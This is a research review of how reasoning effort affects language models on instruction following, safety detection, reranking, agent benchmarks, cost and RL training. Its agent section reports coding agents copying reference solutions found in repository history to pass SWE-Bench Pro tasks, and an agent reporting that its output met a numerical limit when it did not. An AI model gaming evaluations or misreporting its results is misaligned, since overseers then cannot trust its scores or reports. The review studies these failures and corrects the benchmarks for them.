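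They also tried four remedies. Adding corrected examples to the prompt lowered several models' scores, cutting Llama 3.1 70B from 77.3% to 44.5% on IFEval. Having the model review its answer raised Qwen2.5-7B from 57.7% to 74.3%, well above its 63.6% for direct answers, but made some of the smallest models worse. Letting the model choose whether to reason helped more on ComplexBench than on IFEval. The most consistent remedy was a separate classifier, trained for each model, that decided when to reason. Even so, 10 of the 13 models listed for IFEval scored lower with the classifier than when they weren't asked to think. That comparison is approximate because half the prompts were used to train the classifier.

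### Training that weakens obedience

Comparisons between an instruct model and a reasoning model trained from it show much larger losses. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested three such pairs on IFEval and on FollowBench, a similar benchmark that uses GPT-4o-mini as a grader. The table gives scores in per cent, with the instruct model first.

| Pair | IFEval | FollowBench |
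|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B / R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 90.4 / 78.7 | 61.8 / 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B / s1-32B | 81.0 / 58.0 | 60.1 / 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B / OlympicCoder-32B | 80.0 / 57.1 | 59.1 / 46.7 |

All three reasoning models were trained to imitate reasoning traces, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. They may have lost some of the instruction-following ability they gained in earlier training. R1 had further general training, which would explain why it trails V3 by only 1.9 points.

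Fu and colleagues also built MathIF, a test that attaches one to three rules to each of 420 mathematics problems. The best of 23 models, Qwen3-14B, followed every rule in 50.7% of its responses. The test had no matched non-reasoning models, so the low scores don't show that reasoning was responsible.

Models broke more rules when their reasoning traces were longer, but they also broke more on harder problems, which need longer traces. Qwen3-32B followed every rule on 73.3% of the school problems from GSM8K and on 18.3% of the AIME competition problems. Li and colleagues, whose prompts were mostly not mathematical, found no meaningful relation between trace length and how well models followed instructions.

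Experiments that changed the trace provide better evidence. When Fu and colleagues inserted "Wait" to prolong the reasoning of a small model distilled from R1, it obeyed fewer rules on GSM8K. When they restated the rules at the end of the trace, Qwen3-32B obeyed every rule in 59.3% of responses, up from 43.8%, but its accuracy on the mathematics fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. These results fit their suggestion that a long trace puts too much text between the rule and the answer. But repeating the rules might also help a model that answers directly, which they did not test.

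### The same weights, with thinking on and off

*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) separates the effect of thinking from that of training. It tested five Qwen3 models and four of Tencent's Hunyuan models on IFEval, removing the reasoning trace before scoring. With thinking, the share of prompts on which a model followed every instruction fell by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points for the Qwen3 models. The share stayed level for one Hunyuan model and rose by 1.5 to 3.3 points for the other three.

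Those averages are small because larger changes mostly cancel out. The table shows how many points the pass rate changes when thinking is on.

| Type of rule | Examples | Qwen3, pooled | Hunyuan, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and structure | Number of words, frequency of a letter | +5.3 | +10.6 to +20.1 |
| Exact form | No commas, all lower case, a fixed final phrase | −8.5 | −5.3 to −9.6 |
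| Other | Required keywords, a title, valid JSON | +0.6 | +1.6 to +4.1 |

Senthil Kumar sorted the rules into these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the split in the Qwen3 column partly results from that sorting. The Hunyuan column is a fairer test because the groups were already fixed, and all four models show the same pattern. Li and colleagues concluded from reading individual responses that reasoning helps with exact endings, among other things, but Qwen3 met that rule less often with thinking on.

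Output length accounts for much of the loss on instructions about exact form, since a longer answer has more chances to break a rule, for example with a stray comma. For Qwen3, the loss was 8.5 points overall but about 2 among pairs of answers with similar lengths. Forgetting the rule seems a less likely cause, because reasoning traces often mentioned the rule, and their relevance to it barely predicted whether the answer followed it.

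Between 10% and 24% of prompts changed from pass to fail or the reverse when thinking was switched on. Some of these changes would probably occur between any two differently worded responses, but the study doesn't report how many. Qwen3 also dates from 2025, and the same test cannot be run on the strongest current models. Larni and colleagues tested newer models on recognising palindromes, but that is a different task from following a rule about one's own output.

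### Detection when false alarms must be rare

A detector's recall is the share of harmful items that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. The detector gives each item a score from 0 to 1 and flags those that score above a threshold chosen by the operator. A higher threshold means fewer false positives but also lower recall.

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors with and without reasoning on two tasks: recognising unsafe text and answers that the supplied documents don't support. Each detector's score was the probability it gave to the label "Unsafe" or "FAIL", either immediately or after a reasoning trace. Reasoning generally raised accuracy at the default threshold of 0.5, but detectors without reasoning did better when the threshold was set to flag at most 1% of harmless items. Under that limit, a version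 of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned to detect unsafe text had an average recall of 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without.

The table applies the study's average rates for this model to a hypothetical set of 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful messages. The exception is the direct detector at the default threshold, whose figures are invented to represent a slightly less accurate detector.

| Threshold | Mode | False alarms | Harmful messages caught | Total errors |
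|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Reasoning | 153 | 77 | 176 |
| Default | Direct (invented) | 200 | 70 | 230 |
| Strict | Reasoning | 10 | 14 | 96 |
| Strict | Direct | 10 | 40 | 70 |

At the default threshold, the detectors only need to score harmful messages above 0.5 and harmless ones below it, and the reasoning detector makes fewer mistakes. When only 10 false alarms are allowed, a harmful message must outscore nearly every harmless one to be flagged. The reasoning detector initially flags 230 messages, of which 153 are harmless and 77 are harmful. If all 230 had the same score, the operator would have to choose among them at random, and a selection with 10 harmless messages would include about 5 harmful ones. Using the detector's actual scores, it includes 14, so the scores help tell harmful messages from harmless ones, but only a little.

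The scores are uninformative because reasoning pushes them to the extremes. With reasoning on, most scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, even when the verdict was wrong. With it off, more fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and scores for wrong verdicts tended to be less extreme. Chegini and colleagues also stopped a trace after every token and measured the score. For one harmless message, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning went on. This is probably because "Unsafe" is almost the only label that fits once a trace has concluded that a message is unsafe, so the label's probability measures agreement with the trace more than certainty about the message.

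How the score is obtained therefore matters. On nine safety datasets, the reasoning model QwQ-32B had an average recall of 16.8% with reasoning and 30.6% without, at the same 1% limit. When the model instead stated its confidence as a number, recall was 15.5% with reasoning and 10.0% without. Reasoning no longer lowered recall, but both results were well below the recall from the direct detector's label probabilities.

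Reasoning can still improve detection under a strict limit on false alarms if it produces very few to begin with. On CovidQA, a set of questions about COVID-19, QwQ-32B wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the sound answers at the default threshold. When false alarms were limited to 1%, its recall was 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without.

Averaging the scores with and without reasoning raised recall on CovidQA to 79.2%. Across the six datasets of unsupported answers, the average roughly matched or beat the better mode on both accuracy and recall at the strict limit. If two messages both score 0.99 with reasoning but 0.8 and 0.3 without it, their averages are 0.895 and 0.645, so the operator can tell them apart. Averaging requires running the model twice on every item.

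Reasoning doesn't always help at the default threshold either. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) tested Gemini, Claude and GPT models on messages designed to manipulate an AI system. Every model had a better F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, when thinking was off. But the thinking was brief (a budget of 1,024 tokens for Gemini and Claude, and low effort for GPT), so the result is weak evidence about longer reasoning.

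### Ranking and grading

Ranking passages by relevance in search poses a similar problem, because passages may be relevant to different degrees. In *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of Qwen2.5 models on the same 386,000 examples, with R1's reasoning traces included for only one model in each pair. They measured NDCG@10, which is higher when the most relevant passages appear near the top of the first ten results.

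On ordinary web searches, the direct rankers scored about 4 to 5 points higher than the reasoning rankers at all three model sizes. On BRIGHT, a benchmark designed to require reasoning, they scored 1.0 to 3.4 points higher. The reasoning rankers did better on some parts of BRIGHT, including competition mathematics at every size. At 3 billion parameters, the reasoning ranker also scored 24.3 on Stack Overflow programming questions, against 16.9 for the direct ranker.

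Scores bunched near 0 or 1 again seem to be part of the cause. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning ranker gave almost no passages a score between 0.1 and 0.9, while its non-reasoning counterpart scored 11.4% of passages in that range. When Jedidi and colleagues switched off the reasoning ranker's trace, its scores spread out and its result on BRIGHT rose from 27.8 to 30.8, even though its yes-or-no judgments on web searches mostly got worse.

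Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, tried to fix the reasoning rankers, using Qwen3 models. After reinforcement learning, these matched direct rankers' yes-or-no accuracy in eight of nine comparisons but still ranked passages less well in all nine. Training on five grades of relevance improved both kinds, but the direct rankers still did better. But some of the remaining gaps are negligible. On one test, the 14-billion-parameter reasoning ranker trained with reinforcement learning scored only 0.3 points below the direct ranker, whose score had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across training runs.

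Chen and colleagues argue that fine differences in relevance get lost when a model has to express them in words. Their evidence comes from Qwen3-8B, which they trained to write its label both before and after the reasoning. Ranking by the earlier label scored 72.7 on one test, compared with 68.2 for the later one. But the later label repeated the earlier one, so the model may have been nearly certain of it just because it was copying. The model can also reread the passage after reasoning, so the information doesn't all have to pass through the written reasoning.

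Reasoning helps a grader more when it only has to choose the better of two responses, because it doesn't need to produce a finely graded score. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that thinking made Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters about 10 points more accurate on RewardBench, a test of such choices. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on RewardBench and two other tests. Reasoning helped most on mathematics and code, where a grader can check the steps. On safety and factual knowledge, it helped little and sometimes hurt. In some of the failures, the reasoning grader chose the worse response after bringing in irrelevant considerations.

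## Does more reasoning help agents that work over many steps?

The experiments so far mostly scored a single answer. An AI agent works in a loop. The model writes a command, such as one that opens a file or runs a test, a program carries it out, and the model reads the result before writing the next command. An agent can therefore check a guess by trying it. Extra reasoning may help it plan or replace a test it should have run. The effort setting changes how much an agent reads and checks as well as how much it reasons, and lower effort means fewer and shorter tool calls (requests to run a program), according to Anthropic's documentation.

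### Reasoning in place of action

*The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models as coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software projects. An agent succeeds if its code changes pass a set of tests. The paper defines overthinking as relying on internal reasoning instead of feedback from the environment, so the term here covers lost accuracy as well as wasted tokens.

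Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 4,000 runs for overthinking on a scale from 0 to 10, without information on whether each run had succeeded. The scores were based on three patterns: planning at length without acting, issuing several actions without waiting for the results, and ending the task without checking the outcome. Four experts scored 20 of the runs by hand, and their scores correlated strongly with Claude's.

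Models with higher average scores solved fewer problems. Each extra point was associated with a success rate 7.9 percentage points lower among reasoning models and 15.9 percentage points lower among non-reasoning models. The average score was 3.5 for reasoning models and 2.2 for non-reasoning models.

This is a correlation across different models, and weaker models may both fail more often and lose track of their environment. Smaller models did have higher overthinking scores, and Cuadron and colleagues suggest that such models fall back on their own reasoning after repeated failures, in which case failure causes the overthinking. Part of the correlation also comes from the scoring, because the judge is instructed to give a 10 to an agent that declares a problem fixed without having applied the fix, and such a run can hardly succeed.

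The score doesn't measure the amount of reasoning either. At low effort, o1 had a higher overthinking score than at high effort (2.8 compared with 2.4) and solved fewer problems (21.0% compared with 29.1%). Running o1 twice at low effort and keeping the run with the lower score raised its success rate to 27.3%. The score can therefore identify runs that went badly, but this doesn't show that less reasoning would have improved them.

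The length of a run is just as hard to interpret. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that coding agents take more steps on harder tasks, which makes failed runs look long. On 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not, the successful agents took more steps, but they may have been the stronger models.

Customer service provides a better-controlled example of private reasoning making agents less successful. In *Thinking Is Not Telling*, Li, Oh and colleagues (2026) made agents write themselves a note before every step, using a "think" tool that the customer could not see. Across five models and three kinds of task, this lowered the success rate in 10 of 15 combinations. GPT-5 fell from 74.8% to 69.6% on retail tasks and from 50.7% to 42.0% on airline tasks.

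In one retail task, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose from an order. Without the tool, GPT-4o explained that it could cancel only the whole order, and the customer decided to keep the order. With the tool, it left out this restriction and asked only for the reason for cancelling, so the customer agreed to the cancellation. When Li and colleagues inserted the missing information into failed conversations, agents more often made the right change next. GPT-5 already reasons without the tool, so the experiment tests the effect of compulsory notes rather than that of the ordinary effort setting.

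An agent can also reason through a step instead of using a tool. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes an agent that did a calculation in its reasoning trace and got it wrong. With thinking off, it had correctly used a program. Such examples show how reasoning can do harm, but they don't establish how often it does.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They tested three Claude models with reasoning off and on, and o4-mini at low and high effort, on up to nine agent benchmarks. In 21 of 36 comparisons, more reasoning gave equal or lower accuracy. The paper's summary says that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, but the 21 include ties. If effort made no difference, we would expect at least half of the comparisons to fall in that group by chance. The result is therefore weak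 evidence that more reasoning lowers accuracy, though it does show that these 2025 models gained little consistent benefit from it.

### Eight models at different effort levels

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, varied the effort setting of eight newer models while keeping the tasks, prompts and agent software the same. They used AIME 2026 and GPQA-Diamond to test single answers. They tested agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 tasks carried out by typing commands into a computer terminal, and on 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, which has larger programming jobs from real projects.

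Higher effort usually helped on Terminal-Bench, where six of the eight models solved more tasks at their highest effort level than at their lowest level with reasoning on. GPT-5.6-luna rose from 49.4% to 70.8% of tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5 from 57.3% to 75.3%. GLM-5.2 stayed at 71.9%, and Kimi K3 fell from 77.5% to 73.0%. One model, Inkling, did best with reasoning off, solving 42.7% of tasks, compared with 29.2% to 37.1% at its four reasoning levels. Some of Inkling's slower attempts may have run out of time, even though Sun and colleagues tripled the benchmark's time limits for it.

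A model can solve more tasks overall at higher effort and still fail some that it solved at lower effort. On Terminal-Bench, all eight models failed some tasks at their highest effort level that they had solved at their lowest. When effort rose from high to xhigh (extra-high), GPT-5.6-sol gained five tasks and lost eight, so its total fell from 76 to 73 of 89. A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

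Each model attempted each agent task only once per effort level, so solving a task at a lower level and failing it at a higher one does not necessarily mean that the extra effort did harm. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task at either level, then by chance alone it will solve the task only at the lower level a quarter of the time and only at the higher level a quarter of the time.

To check this, Sun and colleagues analysed published results from DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks, for five of their models. Each model had four attempts per task at each effort level, and a task counted as lost only if all four attempts at the higher level failed. Losses still occurred at every step up in effort. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, gained 7 tasks and lost 12 between high and xhigh. But chance can still produce losses with four attempts. A task that a model solves a quarter of the time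 at both levels will appear lost about 22% of the time. Sun and colleagues found that losses occurred at rates comparable to chance, and do not treat them as evidence that higher effort lowers the probability of solving a particular task.

### What the extra effort costs

Sun and colleagues measured the cost of unnecessary effort by comparing costs on tasks that a model solved at every effort level. On Terminal-Bench, xhigh effort cost 2.5 times as much as low effort for GPT-5.6-sol and 3.0 times as much for Claude Sonnet 5. On the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6-sol's average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24 per task.

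More than two fifths of that increase came from text the model read, because it made 28.4 calls per task instead of 14.7. At each call, an agent reads the whole history of the task again. If every step adds t tokens, then over n steps it reads

t × (1 + 2 + … + n) = t × n(n + 1)/2

Five steps require 15t tokens of reading and twenty steps require 210t, which is 14 times as much for four times the steps.

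Switching reasoning off can cost more because the model may make more calls. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every reasoning level, it made 5.4 calls at low effort and 21.5 with reasoning off. Its charges for reading input rose about twelvefold, far more than it saved on reasoning tokens, and the total cost was 4.6 times as high. Low effort can also use more tokens per solved task than higher effort when failed attempts are counted. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 used 13,274 tokens per solved task at low effort, 9,741 at medium and 11,652 at high.

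### Solutions the agent could look up

SWE-Bench Pro uses problems that programmers have already solved. The original test environment included each project's version history, which could contain the official solution. GPT-5.6-sol read this solution on 15.9% of tasks at low reasoning effort and 75.0% at xhigh.

With reasoning off, the model wrote a working solution to one task for $0.19. With reasoning set to xhigh, it did the same work, then found the reference fix, copied it over its own file and confirmed that the two matched. Both runs passed, but the xhigh run cost $1.00.

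Sun and colleagues corrected the environment by removing the history and blocking most internet access. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved at its lowest level with reasoning on and at its highest level.

| Model | Original, lowest | Original, highest | Corrected, lowest | Corrected, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 38.6 | 84.1 | 47.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 56.8 | 72.7 | 50.0 | 61.4 |
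| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.4 | 77.3 | 59.1 | 59.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.5 | 79.5 | 56.8 | 50.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.9 | 70.5 | 54.5 | 43.2 |
| Inkling | 18.2 | 65.9 | 25.0 | 54.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.9 | 93.2 | 54.5 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.1 | 84.1 | 54.5 | 72.7 |

The average gain from higher effort falls from about 26 points in the original environment to 8 in the corrected one, and GPT-5.6-sol's gain of 16 points disappears. The scoring may understate what high effort can do, because in both environments a run that cost more than $5 counted as a failure. Each of the 44 tasks is worth 2.3 points, and the two declines in the corrected environment are of only three and five tasks, so they are weak evidence that higher effort hurts performance.

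A model that looks up an answer may still be able to find it unaided. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them.

Faulty tests may explain part of the remaining drop. OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken. In one task, the instructions show a single space at the start of a line, but the hidden test requires two. A copied reference fix passes such a test, while a solution that follows the instructions fails. Sealing the environment can therefore lower a score even when the model's own work is correct.

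A similar check on another benchmark removed less of the gain. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain tested Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Multilingual for Cursor, which makes coding tools. Raising effort from low to maximum increased the score from 79.5% to 91.2% with normal access and from 74.4% to 82.0% with the history and most of the internet blocked, so about two thirds of the gain remained.

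The strongest models have little room to improve on the repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro by Dan and colleagues. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of its 642 tasks without internet access, so testing whether more effort helps that model would require a different benchmark.

### Harder tasks and newer agents

Recent Claude and GPT models often do better on harder tasks with more reasoning effort. *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on data analysis for large companies, reports that the GPT-6 and Claude models improved with each increase in effort, gaining 1.9 to 11.5 points between high and extra-high effort. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) found that the Claude 5.5 models improved steeply with more effort on a test of scientific judgment, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemma and Muse did not.

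Some other models in *Argo-Bench* scored less than 2 points lower when effort rose above medium, a drop within the margin of error. One possible cause, similar to truncation, is running out of context window, the maximum amount of text a model can read at once. The window has to hold the agent's whole history, and longer reasoning fills it sooner. All 65 runs that exhausted the window came from Qwen 3.8 Max, one of the models whose scores dropped.

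Agents can also run out of time. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, ran two Claude models on 25 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 12 tasks at low effort, 19 at high and 17 at xhigh, while Claude Opus 5 solved 17 at low, 18 at high and 16 at xhigh. All six timeouts occurred at high or xhigh. Opus 5 solved two tasks at low effort that it failed at xhigh. In one xhigh run it timed out with no fix, and in the other it changed more than it needed to and broke working code. Neither reversal recurred when the researchers repeated the runs.

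Scores can vary more between runs at the same reasoning effort than between effort levels. In *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 analysed particle-physics data three times at each of four effort levels, and was scored as a percentage of an expert's result. At low effort, it never exceeded 11%. It averaged 36% at medium effort, 49% at high and 38% at maximum, but the three medium runs ranged from 8% to 89%. Low effort was clearly too little, but the runs varied too much to rank the higher levels.

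How long an agent keeps working may matter more than how much it reasons at each step. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) tested Opus 5.5 on building software that runs a language model efficiently, and measured the income the software could earn. Below maximum effort, the agent stopped early despite instructions to use all the available time. It worked for 3.8 hours at low effort, 7.2 at high, 9.4 at medium and 10.9 at xhigh, and income rose in the same order. Each level was run only once, so the high-effort run may have stopped before the medium one by chance.

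### Starting low and escalating after failure

If low effort is enough for some tasks but not others, a user would like to choose a level for each task. Sun and colleagues asked the models to choose from the task description before starting, but their choices were not consistently better than random ones. A simpler method that worked better was to start the agent at the lowest effort level with reasoning on, then retry from scratch at the highest if an external check showed that it had failed.

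Let p be the share of tasks solved at low effort, and let c and C be the average costs of a low-effort and a high-effort run. If tasks that fail at low effort cost no more than average to retry, the expected cost is

c + (1 − p) × C

Trying low effort first, and escalating to high effort only when it fails, costs less on average than always using high effort if the share of tasks that low effort solves is greater than the cost of a low-effort run divided by the cost of a high-effort run. For example, if a low-effort run costs a quarter as much as a high-effort one, escalation saves money as long as low effort solves more than a quarter of the tasks.

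Sun and colleagues used their recorded runs to compare escalating the reasoning level with always using the highest level. On Terminal-Bench, escalation solved more tasks for all eight models and cost less for four of them. For GPT-5.6-sol, the success rate rose by 5.6 percentage points and cost fell by 17.4%, but for DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost rose by 88%. On the corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro, the median cost saving was 15.5%.

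In this calculation, escalation could not have solved fewer tasks than the fixed setting, because it counts every task solved at either level. It also allows two attempts, while the fixed setting allows one. On DeepSWE, Sun and colleagues gave every method up to two attempts. GPT-5.6-sol solved 59.6% of tasks with two low-effort attempts (at an average cost of $1.69 per task), 76.8% with escalation ($3.80) and 79.9% with two attempts at xhigh ($6.04). Escalation therefore cost 37% less than two attempts at xhigh, and its success rate was 3.1 percentage points lower.

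All these results rely on the benchmark's own grader to detect failure, and most users have no equivalent. A programmer can run the project's existing tests, but these may miss the problem. In another experiment by Weinberger and Hozez, Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes passed every visible test but failed the hidden ones because it had not read a requirements file. A rule that escalated when a visible test failed would not have triggered in those cases. The researchers also simulated a rule that escalated on signs of trouble during the 25 hard tasks. It triggered on about two thirds of them and gave no better balance of cost and success than a fixed level.

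An agent's own assessment of its work is a poor substitute for an outside check. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) found that agents building statistical models often overestimated how well those models would perform, and that higher effort did not make their estimates more realistic. Sun and colleagues found that agents spent more steps on checking at higher effort, both on tasks they solved and on tasks they failed. On one Terminal-Bench task, GPT-5.6-sol at its highest effort reported that its output met a numerical limit, but the grader found that it did not. The low-effort run had passed the same task.

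A faulty checker can also trigger retries of correct work. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Opus 5 appeared to fail 2 of 31 operations in a software project, and the researchers chose the task to see whether more effort would help. Both failures were errors in their checking program. After they fixed it, the model scored 31 out of 31 at all five effort levels.

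## Does reasoning training add ability that the base model lacked?

Allowing repeated attempts can change which model comes out ahead. On several mathematics benchmarks, a base model given hundreds of attempts at each problem solves at least as many problems as the reasoning model trained from it. Researchers disagree about whether reasoning training teaches a model new ways to reason or only helps it find solutions that it could already write occasionally.

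### What repeated attempts measure

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. It doesn't measure whether the model can identify the correct answer, so it reflects practical performance only when something else can, such as a program that runs tests on code.

To estimate pass@k for a problem, researchers sample n answers, where n is at least k, and count the number c that are correct. Then

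pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain only wrong ones. If 1 of 4 answers is right and k is 2, then 3 of the 6 possible pairs are all wrong, so pass@2 is 0.5. This estimator is unbiased, meaning that it gives the true value on average. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k gives 0.44 here and tends to be too low. The score for a benchmark is the average over its problems.

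Suppose a base model solves each of a test's two problems with probability 0.1 per attempt. After training, it solves the first with probability 0.9 and never solves the second.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@7 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.999 |
| Trained | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The trained model is much better for a user who wants one answer. But the base model overtakes it at seven attempts, because training left the model unable to solve the second problem.

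### Where the curves cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to look for this pattern. For mathematics, they started from true base models (Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters). For programming and for mathematics with pictures, the starting models had already received further training, so they were "base" models only in a loose sense. The models typically had 128 to 1,024 attempts at each problem.

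With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better than the base models, in some cases by almost 30 points on AIME 2024. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then passed them. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

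Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to write solutions it could already produce and less likely to write some of the rarer ones, an effect researchers call sharpening. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by distillation on R1's reasoning traces solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, presumably because it had learned methods from a stronger teacher.

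Sharpening is plausible because a model learns nothing from a group of responses that are all wrong. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts includes a right answer only about 1.6% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most require new kinds of reasoning therefore give the model no reward to learn from. It proposes a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, to get around this.

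Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and tested it during training. The table gives scores in per cent. The first test has 821 new problems from the same source as the training problems.

| Training steps | Same source, pass@1 | Same source, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
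| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The trained model's drop in performance relative to the base model at 256 attempts is small at first and grows with training. After 150 steps, the trained model was slightly ahead of the base model on MATH-500, as were the models trained with the study's five other algorithms. The data therefore better support the claim that training adds little at large k than the claim that it always reduces performance there.

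The later losses may also be due to the small training set. Training used only 2,000 problems, with 128 in each step, so by step 450 the model had trained on each one about 29 times. Its pass@1 on those problems had reached 42.5%, compared with 28.3% on new ones. Training on so few problems for so long may narrow a model's methods more than training on a larger and more varied set would.

### Lucky guesses and longer training

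A model can reach a right answer through wrong reasoning, and more attempts make this more likely. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K and 5 of 6 on AIME 2024. Its successes were therefore not all guesses, but six problems are too few to estimate how much guessing raised its AIME scores.

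Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked the reasoning on a larger scale in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the working were correct, and used an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 to judge the working. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model trained from it. The base model caught up under ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed well ahead under the stricter measure on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, even at 1,024 attempts.

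This is the best evidence that guessing inflates base models' scores, though it depends on the judge. The measure requires working to be complete as well as accurate, so a base model that found a valid method but skipped steps could fail. The advantage was clearest on the hardest competition problems and much less clear on MATH-500 and another competition set, where the base model soon found valid solutions. Training brought no improvement on Minerva. Guessing can't easily explain the results on code either, because a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck.

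Wen and colleagues argue theoretically that rewarding only the final answer still favours correct reasoning. Suppose that 20% of a model's attempts use correct reasoning, and that these reach the right answer 90% of the time, compared with 10% for the rest. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, with a standard deviation of about 0.44. Each attempt is scored by subtracting the average from its reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Attempts with correct reasoning therefore score (0.9 − 0.26)/0.44, or about +1.5, on average, and those with flawed reasoning about −0.4, so training makes correct reasoning more common. But the argument assumes that the model already reasons correctly some of the time, so it is compatible with sharpening, in which training makes existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones.

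Another objection is that the training was too short or too narrow to produce anything new. NVIDIA's ProRL method trains for many more steps, which the company reports extended what models could solve before progress levelled off. Its developers saw new patterns of reasoning but also, according to Wen and colleagues, a loss in pass@k. Wen and colleagues cite a clearer exception, AceReason-Nemotron, which stayed ahead of its starting model at up to 1,024 attempts, most visibly on recent programming problems. They also note that the Apple study of puzzles found the usual catching-up on mathematics but a different pattern on complex puzzles. Whether training extends what a model can solve therefore seems to depend on the task and the training.

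### A few decisive tokens

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the exact places where training changes a model's output. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with reinforcement learning and tested it on 120 AIME problems. They then had the base model write the answers with occasional help from the trained model. At each step, they compared the two models' most likely next tokens. If the tokens differed, they used the trained model's token, and otherwise they sampled from the base model.

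The program recovered 90.5% of the improvement in pass@1 by borrowing only about 4% of the tokens. A larger run gave the following scores in per cent.

| Method | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 31.0 | 61.6 |
| Trained model | 19.8 | 39.4 | 61.4 |
| Base model with borrowed tokens | 19.0 | 41.7 | 67.5 |

Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model nearly always did, recovered 35% of the gain. But inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule cut pass@1 from 10.0% to 4.5%, although the trained model uses the word often. In one successful answer, a "Wait" borrowed from the trained model came just after a total and led to a check for double counting. Most borrowed tokens were ordinary words, and no simple rule reproduced their benefit.

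These few tokens had large effects because the base model continued from each of them. With the borrowed tokens, its answers averaged 6,217 tokens, up from 3,248. This result weakens one argument for sharpening. Yue and colleagues found that a trained model's answers to two AIME problems were quite probable under the base model, based on an average over all tokens. That average can be high even if the base model would seldom choose the few tokens that matter.

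The base model with borrowing (the hybrid) also solved 6.1 percentage points more problems than the trained model at 256 attempts, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 11.0. The hybrid's lead over the unaided base model was similar but not statistically significant. Training seems to have taught the model useful choices but also made its answers less varied, and the hybrid kept most of the useful choices while losing less variety. The hybrid runs both models at every step, so it is a way to study training rather than a low-compute replacement for it.

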